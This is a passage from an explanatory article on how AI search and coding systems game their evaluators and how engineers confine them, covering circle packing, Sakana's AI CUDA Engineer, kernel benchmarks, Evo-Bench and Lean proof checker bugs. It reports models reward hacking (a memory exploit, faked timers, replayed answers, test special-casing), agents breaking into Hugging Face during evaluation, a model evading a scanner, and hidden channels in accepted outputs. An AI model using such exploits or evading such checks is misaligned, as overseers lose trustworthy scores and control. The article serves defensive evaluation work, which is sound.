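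Suppose that a checker accepts overlaps of up to e, both between circles and across the sides of the square. Take any valid arrangement and increase every radius by e/2. Two circles that used to touch now overlap by e, and a circle that touched a side now crosses it by e/2, so the checker still accepts the arrangement. The total has grown by

27 × e/2 = 13.5e.

| Tolerance e | Added to the total | Share of the record gain |
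|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00135 | 215% |
| 0.00001 | 0.000135 | 21% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000135 | 2% |

With a tolerance of 0.0001, anyone could take Cantrell's arrangement, enlarge the circles and claim a new record by twice Cognizant's margin. A tolerance of about 0.000047 would be enough to match that margin. A tolerance of one millionth is harmless here, but it would not be harmless on the minimum overlap problem, where AlphaEvolve's whole gain was three millionths.

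Cognizant's solver avoids the problem with a last step that rescales the arrangement until it is strictly valid. A separate program, which shares no code with the solver, then checks the coordinates. A sceptic could go further and do without rounding altogether. Two circles with centres (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) and radii r₁ and r₂ do not overlap if

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)².

If the coordinates and radii are finite decimals, both sides of each inequality are fractions, which a computer can compare exactly. The computer makes 351 checks between pairs of circles and 108 against the sides of the square.

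The strict check also makes the discovery easy to trace. Cognizant's team later ran 50 trials of every version of the solver that the agent had written. The first version, which cost about $2.48 to produce, could already find the record arrangement. Spending about $12 more on self-improvement raised the solver's success rate per attempt from 10% to 14%.

### Catching gaming before and after a run

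AlphaEvolve's developers collected the loopholes they had seen and gave the list to a critique agent, a language model that reads the user's setup before the run starts. Users can also test the evaluator on a few programs with little compute. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the critique agent was good at spotting common loopholes, but the search still often found others. The mathematicians usually dealt with this by starting a short run, watching for nonsense, tightening the evaluator and starting again.

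Many users have an assistant draft the evaluator from their description instead of writing it themselves, and some participants rarely write code. One complained that when asked to change a single function, the assistant sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". Language models may therefore write the candidates, the evaluator and the critique of the evaluator for a user who cannot easily read any of the three. Participants mostly judged results by looking at pictures and at the constructions themselves. Large overlaps between circles are visible in a picture, but an overlap of 0.0001 is too small to see.

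Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues' system, adds an inspection after evaluation. Its generators are coding agents, which edit files, run tests and correct their mistakes before submitting a program. When a program passes the evaluator, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper does not build on programs that this second agent rejects.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the 26-circle problem with two OpenAI models as generators. The inspector rejected about 8% of the stronger model's programs in one configuration and 17% in another, but none of the weaker model's. The weaker model was the inspector in every case, so it might have missed some clever tricks. In runs without an inspector, though, the weaker model's best score was a believable 2.636, while the stronger model's exceeded ten billion. These results suggest that the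 stronger model gamed this evaluator more. How well this generalizes is unclear, because the experiment covered one task with two runs per configuration.

The benefit of the inspector is less clear than the need for one. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that it improved the stronger model's search. Yet when they ran that model without an inspector and simply threw out all scores above 3 at the end, the best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as the best with an inspector. The cut-off is safe because circles that do not overlap cannot cover more than the area of the square. For a given total area, the radii add up to most when they are all equal, so the total for 26 circles is at most

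√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

One line of code can enforce this limit without a language model's judgement. An inspector would be more useful against a false score of 2.64, which no such limit excludes, but a comparison of best scores doesn't show how many such scores it caught. With the weaker model, the inspector did more harm than good, since it used up part of a fixed budget and the search ended with lower scores.

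In *Evaluator implementation patterns*, Google Cloud advises customers to test each program in three tiers: whether it is safe to run, whether it is correct, and how well it performs. It says that ordinary code, never a language model, should calculate the scores. It recommends a score such as −10,000 for a program that fails the first tier, and equally large penalties for reward hacking.

For correctness, however, the same guide recommends partial credit, because a search makes little progress if every near miss counts as a complete failure. A program that passes four tests out of five should score 0.8, and even a hard constraint should become a soft penalty that shrinks as a program comes closer to meeting it. One mathematician in the interview study was working on how to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. AlphaEvolve's developers suggested giving credit for cutting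 almost all the edges. The mathematician objected that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", and the developers proposed a heavy penalty for each missed edge.

Users can miscalculate how heavy such a penalty must be. Suppose that the score for 27 circles is the total of the radii minus w times the largest overlap. Increasing every radius by e/2 adds 13.5e to the total and w × e to the penalty, so overlapping the circles raises the score whenever w is less than 13.5. A user who picked w = 10 because it sounded strict would get invalid arrangements at the top of the list. Partial credit is fine for guiding the search, provided that only arrangements that pass a strict check count as results. One participant asked for "the best score that has no violations".

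### Proofs inside the search: quantum programs

All the evaluators so far run a candidate and examine its output. Nobody can do this for large quantum programs, because today's quantum processors are too small and ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted cases. In November 2026, a Google team that includes several of AlphaEvolve's developers replaced testing with proof. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of Gemini 4 agents that write quantum programs together with proofs, which the proof checker Lean then verifies.

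The researchers first write a specification in Lean that states what the program must do and how to count its cost, with gaps for the program, the cost figure and the proofs. In one task, the program has to simulate 218 electrons and a fast-moving helium nucleus among 216 fixed protons, to within a stated error, for every physically allowed state of the electrons. The agents can fill the gaps however they like. Because they can change any file in their workspace, a separate verifier compares each submission with a frozen copy of the specification and confirms that the theorems, definitions and permitted axioms are unchanged, a protection that OpenEvolve's comments failed to give.

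Shirobokov and colleagues measure resource use as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates. Qubits are the basic units of quantum memory, and a T gate is a kind of operation that takes a lot of resources on error-corrected machines.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Energy loss in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
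| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

The fusion result involved a real idea. The earlier method had to allow for impossible states in which many electrons crowd together. The new program moves the electrons onto a grid of positions, where at most two can physically occupy any point, and uses that limit. It reduces the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates.

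Proof contributed much less to the arcsine result, which has the largest reduction. The agents first searched among arcsine programs built from a restricted set of operations, which ordinary computers can simulate, using tests that took seconds. This reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 1/260 of the earlier figure. Proofs in Lean then allowed the agents to use operations that are hard to test, which reduced the cost by another 11%.

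Testing remains an option for some quantum programs if users can tolerate rare failures. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* describes a decoder that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed against a test-based evaluator in October 2026. The design cuts a reserve of temporary qubits from 665 to 19, but fails on about one in ten thousand inputs from the distribution studied. It might fail more often on other inputs, whereas a Lean theorem holds for every input covered by its statement.

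Even so, the agents found loopholes. Some candidates with broken proofs had passed the agents' own Lean checks, and the separate verifier was there to stop them. But it could not catch faults in the specification. In one case, agents lowered the official cost without improving the program by exploiting the way the specification counted Toffoli gates, a common three-qubit operation. The verifier could not catch this because the proof was correct. The researchers and the agent teams closed such loopholes by revising the specification. Some of its faults came to light only when agents exploited them, which weakens the claim by Shirobokov and colleagues that people need to review only the specification before a run.

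Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) points out that the figures come from Google itself. Google DeepMind has published the specifications and proofs, so outsiders can rerun the checks. The reductions also depend on the earlier costs, which the researchers worked out from published estimates.

The specifications leave out error-correcting codes, qubit routing and the physical layout of the machine, all of which affect the resources a program needs. The number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates is therefore a proxy for those resources, and Lean guarantees the value of the proxy. On early machines, qubits will probably be scarcer than gates, so the program with the lowest product may need more qubits than those machines have.

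## The AI CUDA Engineer: when a candidate can reach its own evaluator

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Some of these programs had avoided the correctness check by exploiting a memory fault in the evaluation code. Sakana learned of this from a stranger after publishing its results, whereas the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve usually caught evaluator gaming during a run.

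### The claims and the correction

A kernel is a small program that a GPU runs to perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Most researchers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. When speed matters, specialists write their own kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) set out to automate this work.

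The researchers used KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks that range from single operations to whole neural networks. For each task, language models translated the PyTorch code into a CUDA kernel, and the system checked that the kernel's output matched PyTorch's within a tolerance. The system then used an evolutionary search to look for faster kernels. Each prompt included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel's score was its speed-up, PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

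The median speed-up was 1.34 over all 250 tasks, and 1.52 over the 186 tasks where the kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. On their project page, Lange and colleagues claimed far higher speed-ups for some operations, including 381 for instance normalisation, which rescales image data, and 147 for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

The Twitter user @main_horse tested the kernels and helped establish that the system had bypassed the correctness check. Other outsiders could not reproduce the claimed speed-ups either, according to a 24 February update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana AI conceded in a statement that evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*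 reports that Ha told Nikkei Asia the system had "cheated" and the real gains looked closer to 10% to 100%.

A memory exploit can be simple. Suppose the evaluation code runs PyTorch first, saves a copy of the answer for comparison, and releases the block of memory that held the original. GPU software often assigns the same block to the next program that requests one, without erasing it. A kernel could then request a block of the right size and return it unchanged, and its output would be PyTorch's own answer. The output would match the saved copy perfectly, and the measured runtime would be almost zero.

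In a revised version of their report, Lange and colleagues write that the exploit worked "in a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage can distort a search badly. If 1 kernel in 100 evades the check and the search tries 40 kernels on a task, the chance that at least one evades it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. Such a kernel seems extremely fast, so the system ranks it first and gives it to the models as the best example to build on.

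The company says it has closed the loophole. In one experiment in the revised report, the best kernel for the triangular task has a speed-up of 4.41, compared with 147 on the project page. The revised report still claims speed-ups of at least 50 for a few other operations.

### What robust-kbench changed

In September 2025 the company's researchers published a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, first ran a newer version of their system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13. When they filtered out the tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49, in the middle of the range Ha had given. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already found about 40 flawed tasks in KernelBench. The new filter removed nearly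 90, including all four medium-difficulty tasks whose kernels the revised February report had highlighted.

The filter checks for tasks whose outputs are so close to zero that errors are hard to detect. If every correct answer lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the checker tolerates errors of 0.01, a program that returns only zeros will pass. The filter also checks for outputs that barely depend on the input and for PyTorch references that do unnecessary computation. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified these inefficient references, so the figure of 1.49 depends partly on that model's classifications.

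The paper prints two "cheating" kernels in full. One multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its main diagonal, by another matrix. This only requires scaling each row of the second matrix, but the PyTorch reference does a full matrix multiplication, including all the zeros. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that takes about 69 billion multiplications instead of 17 million. The kernel just scales the rows and runs 51 times as fast as the reference.

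The other kernel has a speed-up of 124 on a task that applies a long chain of operations. One of the last operations is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each list that reaches softmax contains a single number, whose share is always 1, so the final output is the same constant whatever the input, and the kernel just writes that constant.

Both kernels give the right answer for every ordinary input, so calling them cheats is misleading. The problem was a failure of coverage in the tasks, which did not require useful work or a fair comparison. The memory exploit was a failure of soundness, because the evaluator accepted kernels without checking them. This happened because nobody had confined the kernels.

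The robust-kbench benchmark requires a kernel to work with several inputs and sets of starting values, and measures its running time in more than one way. The tasks come from real neural networks and include the calculations needed for training. The best kernels reached a 2.5x speed-up on ordinary calculations and smaller speed-ups on training ones. Some had adapted to the input size used in the search and did worse on other sizes, much like FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics.

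Lange and colleagues also added three language models, each used to check kernels for a different kind of error before they reach the GPU. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time on small test sets. That is far too unreliable for a final check, but they are used only to choose which four of eight proposals to test on the GPU. A kernel must still pass that test, so the models' mistakes can waste time or discard a good kernel but cannot get a bad one accepted.

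### Kernel benchmarks in 2026

*SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark published in March 2026, gives the most detailed count of such exploits. Together, runtime checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Four exploits caused most of the rejections.

| Exploit | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating in lower precision, then converting the result back | 259 |
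| Replacing the timing functions so that they report shorter times | 134 |
| Moving work to a queue that the timer does not watch | 100 |
| Saving answers during the correctness check and replaying them during the timing test | 67 |

These figures include only the exploits that the checks detected. Lower precision is mainly a problem of tolerance, like the overlapping circles in the packing problem, and isolating the program would not prevent it. Replacing the timing functions, by contrast, works only if the candidate can change code that the evaluator uses.

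Stronger models still exploit weak tests. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench tested it on a large table of random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. According to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned any table of this size unchanged and ran a proper kernel for all other sizes. Its apparent 374-fold speed-up was the highest in the benchmark. An accidental bug would be unlikely to come with a correct alternative for every other case, which supports the paper's view that the model did this deliberately. Testing on random numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative would easily fix the problem, because the chance that even 20 of them are all positive is less than one in a million.

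Training on verifier reward can produce similar tricks. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six types. Some programs defined a kernel but never used it, while others called PyTorch's existing operation. These programs could produce correct outputs, but users could already get the same outputs without them.

Benchmark designers now plan for gaming from the start. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Ascend AI processors, builds its defences into the specification and gives credit only for work that the submitted kernel does itself. The verifier in *MusaCoder* (2026) has a verdict for cheating that is separate from those for compilation failures, crashes and wrong answers.

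*RealisticTritonBench* (August 2026) instead installs each kernel in the software that runs a real language model, then measures the model's response time and accuracy. This makes many tricks pointless, because work hidden from a kernel's own timer still delays the response. But it makes small improvements harder to measure. If a kernel takes 5% of the total time, doubling its speed cuts the total by only 2.5%.

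### How a candidate can bypass the verdict

A candidate can break confinement by running as code, sharing memory or files with the evaluator, using a network, or influencing the people who read it. It can then have effects that the verdict does not control.

As with FunSearch, a program has already run by the time the evaluator rejects it. Engineers can limit what each candidate can do by running it in a separate process with its own memory, few permissions, and strict limits on time and computing. The evaluator sends it the inputs, receives the outputs as plain data, and does the timing itself, so the score doesn't change if the candidate replaces its own copy of the timing functions. Kernel benchmarks often separate the candidate from the evaluator less strictly, because a small kernel may run for less time than it takes to start it and move its data. A timer right next to the kernel measures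 such short times better but is easier to tamper with. Some candidates, such as proofs, don't need to run at all, because a checker can read them from an exported file that contains only data.

A program that can read the evaluator's memory or files can copy the right answers, and one that can write to them can change its score. The usual protection is to keep the scoring code and answers out of the candidate's reach and to test on inputs the generator has not seen. Hidden inputs can still miss rare failures. If a program fails on 1 input in 1,000, a test with 100 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of exposing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 inputs. A program that fails only on a single secret input will almost certainly pass.

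Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve customers to search programs for functions that could give access to the wider system, and to confirm that the code outside the editable block is unchanged. A list of forbidden functions blocks only the routes its author thought of, so it cannot replace a separate process. Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable but use the same test inputs every time. It recommends a final test on held-out data too, which reduces the risk of accepting a program that works only on those inputs.

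With network access, a candidate can download published answers, send data out or attack other computers. The simplest protection is to run it without a network connection. If the task needs the internet, engineers can restrict which addresses the candidate can reach and record its traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR judged in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

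People who read a candidate may copy it into a product, believe its comments or borrow its ideas. Engineers can remove the comments, standardise the variable names and have someone test the program before anyone reads the model's explanation of it. But hiding candidates from people can also keep them from finding useful ideas and errors. Reading FunSearch's programs led researchers to a useful symmetry, and Sakana AI learned of its error because an outsider could examine the kernels. The company released about 30,000 kernels, 17,481 of them marked as correct, and suggested training other models on them. Any bad kernels in such a collection can affect people and models that had no part in the original experiment.

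### Evo-Bench: keeping the scorer out of reach

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) combines most of these protections. The benchmark tests whether a language model can improve an agent harness, the code that gives another model its instructions and tools. The generator edits the harness, and a second model with fixed weights uses it for tasks such as searching the web or preparing office documents. The score depends on how well the second model does.

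The generator can read 160 practice tasks, their expected answers and records of earlier attempts. It needs this information to work out what went wrong, but it could also copy the answers into the harness. The final score therefore comes from 448 different tasks that the generator never sees. These tasks are run only after the harness is frozen, and the generator gets no feedback from them.

The generator can write only to the harness and a scratch area. For each attempt at a task, the second model gets a read-only copy of the harness, an empty workspace and the task without its answer. The scoring code, task lists and attempt count are on a host system outside the generator's sandbox. The generator can request at most 20 practice evaluations, which limits how much it can learn about the scorer by trial and error.

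Huang and colleagues could not block internet access, because some tasks require web searches. A scanner therefore checks downloaded material for benchmark answers, and any attempt that uses them scores zero. Since a model might disguise what it has found, a coding agent also reviews the complete record of every run. This review found that MiniMax M3, one of the nine models tested, had evaded the scanner. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and recalculated the model's result. The review relies on a language model's judgement, so it may have missed other cases.

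The scores can still be wrong despite these protections, because a language model grades most of the tasks and can accept a wrong answer even when the generator cannot interfere with it. The best harness raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, compared with 47.5 for a combination of harnesses built by people. Confinement makes it more likely that this gain came from a better harness rather than from tampering, but the value of the gain still depends on the grader's accuracy.

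### What an accepted candidate can still carry

Even perfect confinement lets accepted candidates through, and the generator chooses which acceptable candidate to submit. If K candidates would pass, that choice can carry up to log₂ K bits of information, because each candidate could stand for a different message. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, but a long program might contain 1,000 free binary choices, such as the order of two lines that do not affect each other. That program has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable versions and can carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text or three 256-bit encryption keys.

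A large collection of kernels can carry far more information. If each of the 17,481 kernels that Sakana AI marked as correct had only 100 free binary choices, they could carry about 1.7 million bits, or roughly 219,000 characters. Nobody has reported a hidden message in these kernels, and such a message would be useless unless a person or another program could decode it.

But a generator's choice can also do harm without carrying a message. For example, a hostile generator could submit a kernel that fails on rare inputs the tests leave out. A small number of bits doesn't guarantee safety either, because a wrong yes-or-no answer about whether a bridge can bear a load could kill people. The bit count measures the generator's freedom, while the possible damage depends on what people do with the result.

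Users can often reduce this freedom without losing anything they want. RSA-250 has only one pair of prime factors, so if the specification requires the smaller factor first, K is 1 and the choice carries no information. The generator still has to find the factors. The 512 vectors in FunSearch's cap set can be listed in 512! orders, which could carry about 3,875 bits. Sorting the list removes all of those bits, but the generator can still choose between different cap sets of the same size.

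Programs are harder to standardise. A formatting tool can remove differences in spacing, comments and variable names, but two programs may use different methods to produce the same results. No tool can convert every program to a single standard form, because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

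## The Lean proof checker: a false Collatz disproof and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Lean, the proof checker behind Google's verified quantum programs, checks a proof by reading it, so it avoids many of the problems that GPU code causes. It had two much-publicised tests in 2026. In July it accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and in November it accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is too long for anybody to read. Many of the precautions people took in November addressed faults found over the summer.

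### How a proof becomes a certificate

Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and text. Lean treats mathematical statements as types too, and a proof of a statement is a value of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a proves A and b proves B. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The function that takes (a, b) and returns (b, a) therefore proves that "A and B" implies "B and A". A checker confirms that b proves B and a proves A, so the new pair has the right type. If the function returned (a, b) unchanged, the checker would reject it, because the first item must be a proof of B, and a is a proof of A.

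Such a value, called a proof term, can be enormous, so people and language models usually write shorter instructions from which Lean builds it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how a large, extensible part of Lean called the elaborator translates these instructions into a minimal language, and a small part called the kernel checks the result step by step. If the elaborator or a language model makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the term, so nobody has to trust the search that found the proof.

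Proofs also need axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians merge things they regard as equivalent, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, into one object. Choice picks a member from any type known to have one. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals whether someone assumed the theorem as an axiom or filled a gap with the placeholder "sorry".

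The trusted base therefore includes the kernel, the axioms, the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, and the computer. A fault in any of these can allow a proof of False, a Lean statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, shows how useful this kind of checker is to a generator. Its language model proposes the next steps of a proof, a search explores the promising branches, and Lean rejects invalid steps and recognises finished proofs. DeepMind trained the model on Lean's results, so it learned to favour steps that lead to accepted proofs. Together with a second system for geometry, AlphaProof reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Nature* published the AlphaProof paper in November 2025, according to a timeline by Lean. Nobody has reported that AlphaProof exploited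 a bug in Lean, although its training would have reinforced any false proof that Lean accepted.

### The false disproof

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from de Moura's account of what went wrong.

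The fault concerned inductive types, whose definitions list the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The definition of a nested inductive type passes the new type to another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested type by generating an auxiliary one. Some types have phantom parameters, which their definitions name but never use. These parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them. An invalid expression passed as a phantom parameter could lead to a proof of False.

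The elaborator does check those parameters, so the same definition written as ordinary Lean code would have produced an error. The exploit used a metaprogram, which is code that works on Lean's own data, to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls this an implementation bug, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July. A proof of False can't be right, so this showed that Lean had a bug without any further work on the Collatz conjecture. The disproof alone hadn't shown that, because the conjecture is open and might be false. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after his report.

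Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda inspected the parameters that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which extract one component of a structured value, such as the first half of a pair. It did not check which type the value was supposed to have. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it, about a week before the Lean report, so only users with an outdated copy would have got a false confirmation. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that his model had seen Chen's report.

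### Why two checkers can fail together

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for using several checkers, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a good argument for accidental errors. If two checkers each wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 false proofs, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one false proof in a million.

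The calculation does not apply to somebody who is looking for a proof that both checkers will accept, because that person needs only one, however rare such proofs are. The Collatz disproof was possible because Lean's kernel never inspected a certain expression, so the expression could be anything, including something that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

The work of finding a bug in each of two checkers roughly adds up rather than multiplies. If each bug takes 1,000 hours of computing to find, an attacker needs about 2,000 hours, not a million, plus the time to combine them. Some pairs of bugs can't be combined, because both checkers must accept the whole file and one may reject the part that fools the other. In its release note on the fix, Lean (2026) still recommends nanoda, but tells users who may face malicious proofs to install the latest version.

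Checkers can also share a fault. Mario Carneiro's Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs, didn't help either. It exports the proof as plain data, confirms that it proves the intended statement, and passes it to the kernel. Exporting a proof stops it from interfering with the checker's memory, but can't correct a checker that applies the rules wrongly.

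### More bugs, found with AI

The Collatz bug was one of several. A week earlier, Lean (2026) had announced a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Malicious code could exploit that bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was safe. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to attack Lean and found three more ways to prove False. The September release notes for version 4.34 (Lean, 2026) describe all three.

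One bug involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test never confirms a false equality, but it misses some true ones. It may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored confirmed equalities in groups, so it would accept that a equals c if it had already confirmed the other two equalities. Its answer therefore depended on which equalities it had already tested, and a carefully built input used this inconsistency to derive False.

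Another fault was in a test of whether an expression is a proposition. When the kernel could not determine this, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, which switched off a safeguard. The remaining fault was in memory management. Lean counts the references to each object in memory to determine when to delete it. If a proof created enough references, the 32-bit counter overflowed, and Lean could delete an object that the kernel was still using. This worked on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

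The security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a fault outside the kernel that allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fault was in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. By its logical definition, the function returns an empty text if the requested position is astronomically far past the end, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean normally reasons from the definition, but a command called native_decide lets a proof rely on the compiled program. By using both the definition and the compiled program, the researchers proved that the same text was empty and not empty, and the theorem followed from that contradiction. However, native_decide leaves an extra entry in the list of axioms, so anyone who printed the list would have noticed.

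| Fault | Fixed in | What would expose a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variables in sealed definitions (Hulin) | Lean 4.32.1, July | Comparator |
| Unchecked parameters of nested types (Collatz) | Lean 4.32.2, July | A current version of nanoda |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier ones | Lean 4.34, September | Nanoda |
| Wrong answer about what is a proposition | Lean 4.34, September | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
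| Overflow of the reference counter | Lean 4.34, September | Any checker that does not use Lean's runtime |
| Compiled text function that broke its definition | Lean 4.34, September | The list of axioms |

Lean is not unusually fragile. A March 2026 search with Claude had found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another proof checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which criticises how much work Lean gives its kernel, concedes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

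All these discoveries came from people who asked models to look for faults or help exploit them. Joachim Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (December 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. He works for the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and had reviewed the Collatz fix, so his testimony carries some weight. But he can report only what he has seen, and a successful exploit would be hard to notice. A model did learn the "assume false" trick against another verifier, and the summer's bugs show that models now have the skill to do something similar to a proof checker.

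### Checkers with proofs of their own

A more thorough remedy than adding checkers is to prove that a checker never accepts a false proof. Carneiro had spent years working on such a proof for lean4lean. Breitner wanted something sooner, and on 30 July he asked Claude for a checker that would justify every step as it went. Each expression in Lean would stand for a set, and each statement for the set of its proofs. If the checker simplified one expression to another, it would also have to prove that both stood for the same set. This would have shown that a particular proof was sound, but not that the checker would never accept a false one. The checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra work made it too slow.

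His next attempt, con-leche, comes with a general proof instead. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that sets can stand for all its objects and make all its statements true. In such a model, False would be the empty set and a proof of False would be a member of it, so con-leche cannot accept one. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, and it executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

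This proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. It is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked it, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. Even then, a supposed proof of a false theorem would get past con-leche only if it also exploited an actual error in con-leche. This combination is much harder to exploit than an ordinary bug.

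The proof also applies to con-leche's source code, while computers run the compiled version. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has its own compiler and runtime, so a fault in Lean's is unlikely to affect both programs. In October 2026 Lean began to ship with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command now checks a proof with all of them.

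### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum makes sense only when the real part of the complex number s exceeds 1, but mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are distributed.

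On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Anthropic had reported in August that Claude improved an older result about the zeros of ζ without settling the hypothesis. According to Enter.co, Alpöge then spent about six weeks on the full problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no conventional written proof. The library also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ.

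Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. The questions were whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour.

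The statement was the easiest part to check, because Mathlib already contained it. In ordinary language, the definition is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third condition excludes s = 1 because ζ has no value there, but a Lean function must return something for every input. Experts had vetted the definition before Alpöge's proof existed. Other famous problems have much longer formal statements, which are harder to check against the original problems.

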